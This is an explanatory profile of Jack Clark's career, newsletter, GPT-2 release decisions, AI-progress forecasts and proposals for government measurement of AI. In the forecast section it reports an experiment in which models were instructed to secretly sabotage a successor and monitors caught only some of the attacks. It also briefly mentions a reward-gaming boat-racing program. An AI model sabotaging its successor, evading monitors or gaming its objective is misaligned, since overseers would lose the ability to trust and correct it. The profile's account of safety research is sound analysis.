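# Jack Clark on AI progress, AI policy and "appropriate fear"

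## From technology reporter to OpenAI and Anthropic

Jack Clark is a British-born writer on artificial intelligence, a former policy director of OpenAI and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since 2016 he has written Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. He argues publicly that AI is improving faster than most institutions can follow, that governments should measure it and make its developers disclose more, and that some fear is an appropriate response. He makes this case while working at an AI developer in which he has a large financial interest. Forbes put his net worth at $23.3 billion after Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026, according to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, though Anthropic's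 prospectus describes the pledge as revocable.

### Career

Clark comes from Brighton and studied English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia. He wrote for ZDNet, then spent 19 months covering data systems and cloud networks for The Register, a technology news site, before joining Bloomberg in August 2014 (Roush, 2016, *Bloomberg tech reporter Clark leaves SF bureau*). There he first covered business-technology companies such as Oracle and Dell, and later Google and AI. He has since said that at Bloomberg he was "the world's only neural network reporter" (neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules).

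On 2 August 2016 Clark told a Bloomberg colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that he was leaving journalism because "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the message aloud almost ten years later on the podcast Odd Lots, in a conversation that appears in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Clark said there that he had spent two years printing out research papers and charting how well AI systems recognised images and played Atari games. The curves for vision, sound, video and games all looked to him like the start of one exponential. He had also noticed Nvidia's chips in every paper, but failed to get a story about it published. His editor recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* (Barr, 2025) that he called the career change a terrible idea.

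Clark was charting scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when top scores approach the maximum. Nvidia's chips supplied the compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Scaling means improving AI systems by training them with more compute and data. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

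OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, hired Clark that same month as strategy and communications director (Roush, 2016, *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*). He later became policy director. While there, he wrote a 2016 post with Dario Amodei about a boat-racing program that scored points without finishing the race, and helped found the AI Index, Stanford's statistical survey of the field. In 2018 he and researchers from several institutions co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which described how attackers might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. The paper recommended, among other things, that AI researchers explore ways to assess the risk of misuse before they publish.

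Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with Amodei and five others. He led its policy work until 11 March 2026, when, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), he became head of public benefit and the company launched the Anthropic Institute, which he now leads. Sarah Heck took over public policy. In principle, Heck's team now handles advocacy and Clark's publishes evidence, but Clark was still explaining the company's proposals for regulation on Odd Lots three months later.

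The Institute brought together three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic also announced three founding hires: Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to work on AI and the rule of law; the economist Anton Korinek; and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. In May, Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas for the Institute: how AI spreads through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI's part in research and development. It expects the findings to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which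 is charged with holding the company to the long-term benefit of humanity. The argument for keeping the Institute inside Anthropic is that only the builders of frontier models can see some of the data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check what the Institute leaves out.

### Import AI

Clark has kept the newsletter going through all these jobs. An issue covers a handful of recent papers, reports or company announcements. For each, he writes a headline and a one-line teaser, describes what the researchers did, often quoting them at length, and adds a passage headed "Why this matters", giving his own judgement. The issue ends with Tech Tales, a very short science fiction story followed by a note on what inspired it.

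An item in *Import AI 480* shows how Clark summarizes a result and then interprets it. A startup called Physical Superintelligence had set an AI system to work on a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Under "Why this matters", Clark places the result in the early stages of a "singularity", by which he means a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. That is a large conclusion to draw from one theorem, and a reader can accept the summary without accepting it. Clark's position also weakens the item, because the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and he quotes this detail without pointing out that Anthropic is his own company.

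The Tech Tale in the same issue is about a machine that gives people therapy and a second machine that supervises it. Thousands of human analysts study the supervisor's mind. In the story, adding more machines to the chain had produced reports so abstract that nobody could follow them, which is a real problem in AI oversight.

The readership has grown roughly tenfold by Clark's own figures. An undated blurb that Big Kid Lab preserves, written after he co-founded Anthropic, gives more than 10,000 readers. Clark's *About* page, which predates his change of role, gives 70,000 a week, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, which carries his current title, gives more than 100,000.

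### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 Clark had to apply his worries about misuse to GPT-2, a language model that his own employer had built. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening a user typed, often for several coherent paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Clark and six colleagues announced it on 14 February in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

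Their stated reason was that people could misuse such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. They called the decision an experiment, admitted that they were not sure it was right, and knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work. They hoped to give the field time to discuss the matter. Scaling also contributed to their alarm. Clark (2024) recalls in *Import AI 375* that the team had watched ability jump from the smallest version to the largest, and so took GPT-2 as a sign of the stronger models that would follow.

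At that point, OpenAI had no public timetable for releasing the rest and had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not adopt "staged release" until May. Under this approach, a developer publishes a model in steps, starting with the smallest version, to study misuse before releasing the largest. MIT Technology Review described the change as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

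| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Final report, a stronger detector |

The date of the last step comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), whose title reflects the way much of the press had framed the affair.

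*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) set out what OpenAI and four partner institutions had learned over the nine months. To look for misuse, Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, and monitored forums where disinformation and hate campaigns organised. They found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press attention after the launch, which suggests that OpenAI's warning had itself attracted some of the interest. They acknowledged that monitoring forums reveals little about state-backed groups. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was feasible by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist,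 Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generating propaganda for each ideology.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how credible readers found GPT-2's text. They gave it the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes, and showed people the most readable three or four. Readers judged the output of the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. The gap was wider in an earlier comparison that OpenAI reported in August, in which 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for genuine ones. Choosing outputs by hand raises the scores, though a propagandist could do the same. Kreps and McCain then repeated the work with an automatic pipeline, and OpenAI gave the resulting credibility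 scores as 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from the smallest model to the largest. The small difference between the two larger models made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Readers often noticed inaccuracies and explained them away.

The detectors fell short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would need. A simple classifier told GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, which OpenAI based on a model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest. A detector that misjudges one human-written post in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million such posts.

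Critics had objected from the start that OpenAI overstated the danger and that secrecy would itself do harm. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that restricting access makes sense for destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons. He thought deceptive technologies such as Photoshop lose most of their power once everyone knows what they can do, so publicizing GPT-2's abilities would protect people better than restricting access. He also doubted that the samples were good enough to misuse. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He feared that other laboratories would copy the secrecy, ending a culture in which researchers check and build on each other's code. Zhang later conceded in a correction that he had linked the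 wrong set of raw samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcase. He was also willing to accept a short delay with a fixed end date. Another essay in the magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, supported OpenAI's decision, arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI's reply addressed a more technical argument for openness. GROVER's developers, whose model generated fake news, had argued that publishing large generators helps defenders because a generator is the best detector of its own output. Solaiman and colleagues answered that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They also challenged the detection claim with evidence that RoBERTa, which does not generate text, was better at spotting GPT-2's writing than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity.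 But they conceded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

The nine months may have been quiet because the delay worked or because GPT-2 had posed little danger to begin with. The second explanation seems more likely, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and students at Brown University published a similar one before OpenAI released its own, with no visible wave of abuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as a tactic that some researchers still recommended, but notes how fragile it can be: when Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the model leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

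### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark reassessed the episode in June 2024, in the same issue of Import AI. He thought the list of misuses had been right, since all of them had happened. But they had mostly happened later, with far better systems, and had so far mattered less than he expected. He thought the team had missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online. He attributed part of the error to the attacker they had pictured, a sort of evil OpenAI with the same skills and resources. Few such organisations exist, and misuse grew only once simple interfaces like ChatGPT's made the technology widely accessible. He also regretted making claims, such as the one about impersonation, without running an experiment to support them.

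Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students fit that account, since they published partly to show that the model could be replicated. The GROVER team fits it less well, because it also released its own model gradually. Clark's point about cost is harder to dispute. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, doubling a public estimate to be safe, and at $500 in 2024 by the same method. He concluded that no one can control a technology whose price falls that fast.

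After this reassessment, Clark preferred a few policies that would be good in any future to bold ones designed for a single forecast. He disagreed with proposals to license AI development, halt it worldwide, or make large open models harder to release. He argued that governments seldom give up powers they have acquired, so a mistaken rule may outlast the fear that produced it. He still fully endorsed the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments systematically track what AI systems can do and how they affect society, though he had forgotten it was there. He also thought significant regulation might prove necessary after all if scaling kept producing new abilities, as he expected, but he was not sure anyone had worked out what its drawbacks would be.

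## How Clark judges the speed of AI progress

Clark bases his expectations on scaling. He thinks the field occasionally needs a new idea, but mostly advances by taking a system that works, scaling it up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. He has admitted that he repeatedly underestimated how far scaling would go. Early in 2025 he told Politico that he expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the answer on his blog, tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money, but took this one more seriously because of Clark's newsletter. In June 2026 Clark argued in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that progress would speed up in the coming years, contrary to some popular opinion.

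### The 60% forecast

Clark's most detailed forecast concerns automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do all the research and development of AI, including training their own successors, without human involvement. In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay titled "Automating AI Research", he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and gave 30% for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model well short of the frontier might train its successor within a year or two, since such models cost far less and require the work of far fewer people than frontier models.

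Clark words his prediction in two ways. At the start of the essay he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its successor alone, and near the end he describes a frontier model that is able to do so. Neither version requires a company to let a model try, so people could agree on all the facts at the end of 2028 and still disagree about whether he was right.

Clark judges the speed of AI progress by the overall trend across many benchmarks, and he asks readers to do the same. He acknowledges that each benchmark has flaws.

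| Test | Earliest score | Latest score in the essay | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench: fix real faults in published software | about 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) | – |
| METR time horizon | about 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | – |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks: reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | – |
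| MLE-Bench: build systems for 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) | – |
| PostTrainBench: improve small language models by further training | – | 25–28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026) | 51% |
| Training speedup: make training code run faster | 2.9x (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52x (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 4x in 4 to 8 hours |

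A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it from a set of mostly software tasks. The figure rose 1,440-fold in about four years, which is remarkable, but Clark goes too far when he concludes that people can trust AI systems with tasks that take tens of hours. The time horizon he cites was about 12 hours, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

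PostTrainBench is the hardest of these tests for the models because it compares them with researchers at leading laboratories. The AI system has to improve four small open models on tests of mathematics, coding, medical knowledge and other subjects, and the human score comes from versions of the same models that those researchers prepared for release. In the speedup test, which Anthropic runs on each new model, the AI system rewrites code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The models passed the human score on this test long ago. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect a 52-fold gain in real training runs.

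Looking at many benchmarks together reduces the effect of any flaw found in only one of them, but not of flaws they share. The flaw these six share is that someone else has already chosen the goal and decided how to score it.

### Engineering and invention

Clark concludes from the scores that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. "Large parts" seems right, but "all" is hard to reconcile with PostTrainBench, where the best systems reached about half the human score.

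He also argues that AI could automate research without being very creative. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly enlarge systems, run variations of old experiments and debug. Clark cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. AI has become good at the routine work, so he considers it a safe bet that AI systems can improve themselves, though more slowly than if they had original ideas.

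This second argument is an interpretation of the field's history, and none of the benchmarks tests it. Rare ideas may also matter out of proportion to their number. If each round of scaling eventually runs into a problem that only a new design can solve, a laboratory full of tireless engineers will still get stuck there. Clark acknowledged in May that his evidence of AI creativity was thin. A team of mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 problems left by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. He also saw weak evidence against his view in the lack of a more impressive machine insight in the ten years since Move 37, AlphaGo's famously unexpected move in its 2016 Go match. He gave only a 30% chance for 2027 because of this doubt about creativity.

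If AI R&D has not been automated by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that human invention would have to fix. It helps that he says this in advance, but he would first have to rule out other causes of delay, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or a decision to slow down. He gives a 40% chance that automation won't happen by then, so a miss would count only moderately against his judgement.

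Clark's essay also calculates how alignment errors could compound. He supposes that a method of alignment, meaning a way of making a model behave as its developers intend, is 99.9% accurate, and that each model trains the next. After *n* generations the accuracy is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which gives 95.1% after 50 generations and 60.6% after 500 (Clark has 60.5%). The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same fraction, that the losses are independent, and that nothing repairs them. The last assumption matters most, because if a check between generations repaired nine errors in ten, accuracy after 500 generations would still be about 95%.

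It is unclear whether such checks would work. In *Import AI 481*, Clark reported on an experiment in which Scale AI told frontier models to secretly sabotage a successor while helping to build it. The models succeeded in 180 of 374 runs. Monitors that read the full record of the work caught between 56% and 81% of the successful attacks, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs. The experiment tested what the models could do when instructed, so it doesn't show whether they would sabotage a successor unprompted. But if a model did deliberately pass on a fault, the assumption of independent errors would fail, and the decline could be much steeper than the one Clark described.

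### Anthropic's internal figures

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up the work of an AI laboratory. In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro tried to show that effect in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It discusses recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems design and build their own, more capable successors. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement and that it is not inevitable. They also argue for making a coordinated pause possible.

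As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Clark said the increase was almost tenfold, and the published text does not include this caveat.

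A March survey of 130 research staff found a smaller gain. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Favaro and Clark believe the true figure was somewhat lower, and cite METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The argument would hold even if output had only doubled, since that would still be a large change for a research organisation. But more code does not translate directly into faster progress. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

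The more interesting test measures judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model's or the researcher's next step was better. The model's step was judged better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

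The human had chosen badly at these moments, so the choices were easy to improve on. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently does not favour Claude every time. If the 64% and 20% rates are taken at face value, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were bad ones like those in the first test. The rise from 51% to 64% does suggest that the models' judgement is improving.

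Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

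Favaro and Clark likewise write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. They say it is unclear whether today's training methods can close those gaps. On this evidence, they think it most likely that humans will keep setting the direction while AI does most of the rest. That is some way short of the event Clark had given a 60% chance a month earlier.

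### The forecast against later events

The next evidence on creativity was unfavourable. Researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its work. The graders rejected both attempts, citing poorly motivated experiments, no novel contribution and impenetrable prose. The agent had settled early on a narrow approach and had difficulty changing it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark called this a somewhat bearish signal for short timelines and wrote that the singularity "could be delayed". Two papers are a very small sample, but the test comes closer to measuring creativity than anything in his May essay. In the same issue, he reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

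By October he had moved the other way. Clark wrote in *Import AI 476* that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, where he had previously thought 2028. He gave no new percentage. He was responding to TasteVal, a benchmark on which models design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline of 24 experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, though with wide margins of error. But TasteVal sets the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether models can choose what to work on, which Favaro and Clark had identified as the remaining gap. It therefore seems a weak reason for bringing the date forward.

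Other results from the autumn are consistent with fast progress in engineering. On FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks with a budget for compute and data, Opus 5.5 improved its scores by 58.8 points with $200 per task, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. That gap is far smaller than the one on PostTrainBench, though the tests differ. At the startup Mirendil, one researcher working with AI built a respectable language model in three and a half months. On ProgramBench, where models must rebuild whole programs without seeing their code, the best result rose from zero in May to 18.5%. Clark expects models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2027, so readers can check this forecast earlier.

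METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. In May, Clark had relayed METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra's view that 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not an unreasonable expectation, a level public models have not reached. Favaro and Clark's milder expectation, that tasks taking a skilled person days could come into range this year, has been met. If the doubling continued until the end of 2028, the horizon would exceed 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Clark's forecast could come true without progress accelerating beyond this trend, but only if the trend extends from tasks with checkable answers to research without them.

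On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude. Clark still held in May that AI's contributions to mathematics were suggestive at best, but nobody can maintain that now. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof removes most of the doubt about whether AI can contribute deep ideas to a problem that people have posed. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can choose problems. Mathematics is also easier to check than AI research, because a computer can verify a proof line by line, while an experiment may mislead researchers for months.

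On this evidence, Clark's early 2025 forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 looks good, at least for science and software. The same models remain weak in other areas. Clark has reported that the best model on Realtime-Bench passed 36% of web and game tasks that required timely decisions. He has also reported on a test of understanding what pictures and videos imply, in which the best model scored 53.6 and people scored 93.1.

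About 80% of each group of outside forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*. This does not directly contradict the 60% forecast, because AI could take over research inside a few laboratories while most people's lives changed slowly, a possibility *When AI builds itself* allows for. The forecasters' view is much harder to reconcile with what Clark now tells economists.

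### Growth and jobs

In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Clark forecast economic growth of 3% to 5% a year, modest by his industry's standards. On 17 October 2026, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, he said Anthropic's modelling suggested that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 put the starting point at a little over $30 trillion in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). Reaching $44 trillion from there in four years would take growth of 9% to 10% a year. At 5% a year, the top of Clark's 2025 range, GDP would reach about $37 trillion.

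The larger figure depends on models being able to complete a broad range of tasks on their own and on businesses adopting them quickly, so the two figures are less inconsistent than they look. Clark presented the larger one as possible under those conditions and gave no probability, a qualification that headlines about $44 trillion tend to omit.

Clark argues that AI could speed up economic growth by speeding up science. In the lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he notes that research productivity has fallen for half a century even as the number of researchers has grown. He argues that AI could reverse this by supplying any number of researchers without the 10 or 15 years it takes to train a person. As evidence that AI researchers would be good enough, he describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties,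 but it flagged some of the experts' own answers as wrong. After the experts rechecked their calculations and found errors, its final score was 49 out of 50.

Clark recognises that human oversight and testing capacity could hold this back. The world has about 10 million scientists, too few to oversee a billion virtual ones, and proposing many more drugs won't help if trials can test only a handful. He concluded that countries should build laboratories and robots now, much as he had spent a decade telling governments to build data centres. An IMF staff note, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science*, likewise says that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains. Four years is a short time to build laboratories, run trials and reorganise companies, so the $44 trillion is best read as an upper scenario.

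Clark is less definite about employment. In May he predicted that companies that spend heavily on computers and AI services but employ relatively few people would trade more and more with each other, and he expected this to raise hard questions about inequality and redistribution. 财联社 reported that in Bangkok he acknowledged AI was already eliminating jobs in call centres and customer service. He thought it was adding jobs in scientific research, and called its potential to create work in entirely new industries a major unknown.

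Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, appeared on a panel with Clark the day before his lecture and was more specific. According to *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026), she cited an IMF study in which AI transforms or creates about 10% of jobs and eliminates repetitive work, while people who profit from the boom generate new service jobs. She considered the net effect positive but pointed out that service jobs pay little, so young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs might end up serving coffee. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared this with freer trade, which made the world richer overall but took away the livelihoods of many millions of people.

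Clark expects some work to stay human because people want it to. He told Gita Bhatt, in *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine F&D, that he would send his children to a school with human teachers even if a robot school had better results. He also thought policymakers were likely to underestimate AI's effect on prices. He said that building data centres had already made computers and memory chips more expensive, and that laboratories and robots would add to the demand. Asked what he would do as finance minister of a low-income country, he ruled out expensive power plants and data centres. He would spend a little on labour market data to see which changes were due to AI, and a little on work placements for graduates. He would put the rest into existing companies or other ways of securing a share of the gains from the AI, science and robotics supply chains.

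## What he wants governments to measure and require

Clark has told governments since 2018 to measure AI before they regulate it, and his suggestion that a poor country spend a little on labour market data fits that advice. His other requests build on this. Measuring AI shows officials what they don't know, companies can fill some of the gaps by disclosing information, governments can check those disclosures with tests, and rules can then refer to the tests.

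### Why measurement comes first

The technical argument comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers including Clark. It starts from scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a power law as compute, data and parameters grow together. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can estimate the loss a larger training run will reach before paying for it.

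Specific abilities are harder to predict than overall performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Developers therefore have good reason to build larger models even though they don't know exactly what those models will be able to do.

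Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, as researchers at Stanford University pointed out in 2023. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, and its errors are independent. Its accuracy on whole sums then rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. The ability may have been growing steadily, and a finer measurement would have shown this.

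Even with better scoring, a language model can surprise people because it accepts any text, and an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to try it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any topic. Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that people outside OpenAI had discovered that GPT-3 could do some basic programming. This is a good reason to let many outsiders test a model, since its developer will not think of everything to try.

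### A public measurement service

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) propose that governments permanently monitor the AI systems already on the market and the research that leads to new ones. Much of the material is public. Officials could count papers by field and country, track benchmark scores, record cases of harm, and find out who controls the talent, data and compute. Governments would choose the questions and keep the databases and search tools in public hands, but universities and companies could do some of the technical work under contract.

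Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, then tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark propose making such occasional audits continuous. Regulators could then see which products fell short of a legal standard, including after an update, and a public ranking would steer buyers away from the worst. Governments could also pay for datasets that include people missing from existing ones.

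They worry that a government might set up a measurement office with no connection to actual decisions, so they would begin with small pilot projects, each for a department that needs the results.

The 2021 plan asks little of companies because governments would test what any customer can buy, without seeking privileged access to internal information. They would therefore not test models that a laboratory uses internally but has not released. *The Closing Window* (2026) would require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and would give legal protection to employees who raised concerns. Without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *The Closing Window* also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on published scores.

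Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. Clark's Anthropic Institute does company-funded measurement, so his warning applies to it.

### What the existing data could show

Clark got figures to show legislators from the AI Index, along with a list of missing data. In his 2022 Senate testimony, he used it to argue that the United States and China were roughly level in AI. China had published over 60% more AI papers than the United States in 2021 and filed 51% of the world's AI patents, but American conference papers drew about twice as many citations. These counts measure research activity better than the quality of a country's best systems.

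The Index was weakest on how people were using AI. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told the Information Technology subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (*Game Changers*, 2018) that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, that robotics had no standard test environments, and that little was known about where governments and companies had deployed AI. He suggested making NIST the government's lead agency for measuring AI and holding more public competitions. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995.

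A year later, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) asked the House Science Committee for the equivalent of a public weather forecasting service for AI. He had spent over two years gathering data on AI deployment for the Index, yet a press release, news report or leak was still often the only way he learned that an organisation used an AI system. So he wanted federal agencies to be more open about the AI they buy and use.

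At the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, Clark co-chaired an expert group on classifying AI systems. The framework it published in 2022 describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task. This helps governments treat a film recommender differently from a medical diagnostic tool, but it doesn't test how well either works.

Compute looked like the best early sign of who is likely to build highly capable models, and Whittlestone and Clark suggest watching where companies use large amounts of it. Clark told the Science Committee that the compute behind leading AI results had grown 300,000-fold in six years, when Moore's Law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have produced a 12-fold increase.

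But as training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable, as the falling cost of training GPT-2 illustrates. Developers may also spread training over many sites so that no single data centre stands out, as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript of a hearing at which Clark also testified. Training compute also doesn't measure how much a finished model gains from computing for longer before it answers. Officials can use compute to decide where to look first, but they still have to test the model.

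Clark also wants researchers outside the companies to have enough compute to do such testing. In 2022 he estimated that training a frontier model cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, which only a few mostly private organisations could afford. He supported the National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared public computing, so that academics could work close enough to the frontier to check the safety of the newest systems. He later testified that Anthropic had endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the resource, and was one of 25 non-governmental partners in the resource's pilot.

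### Regulators that compete

While Clark was at OpenAI, he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments decide what regulation must achieve and let private regulators compete over how to achieve it. This would allow measured outcomes to be enforced without expecting governments to match the industry's expertise.

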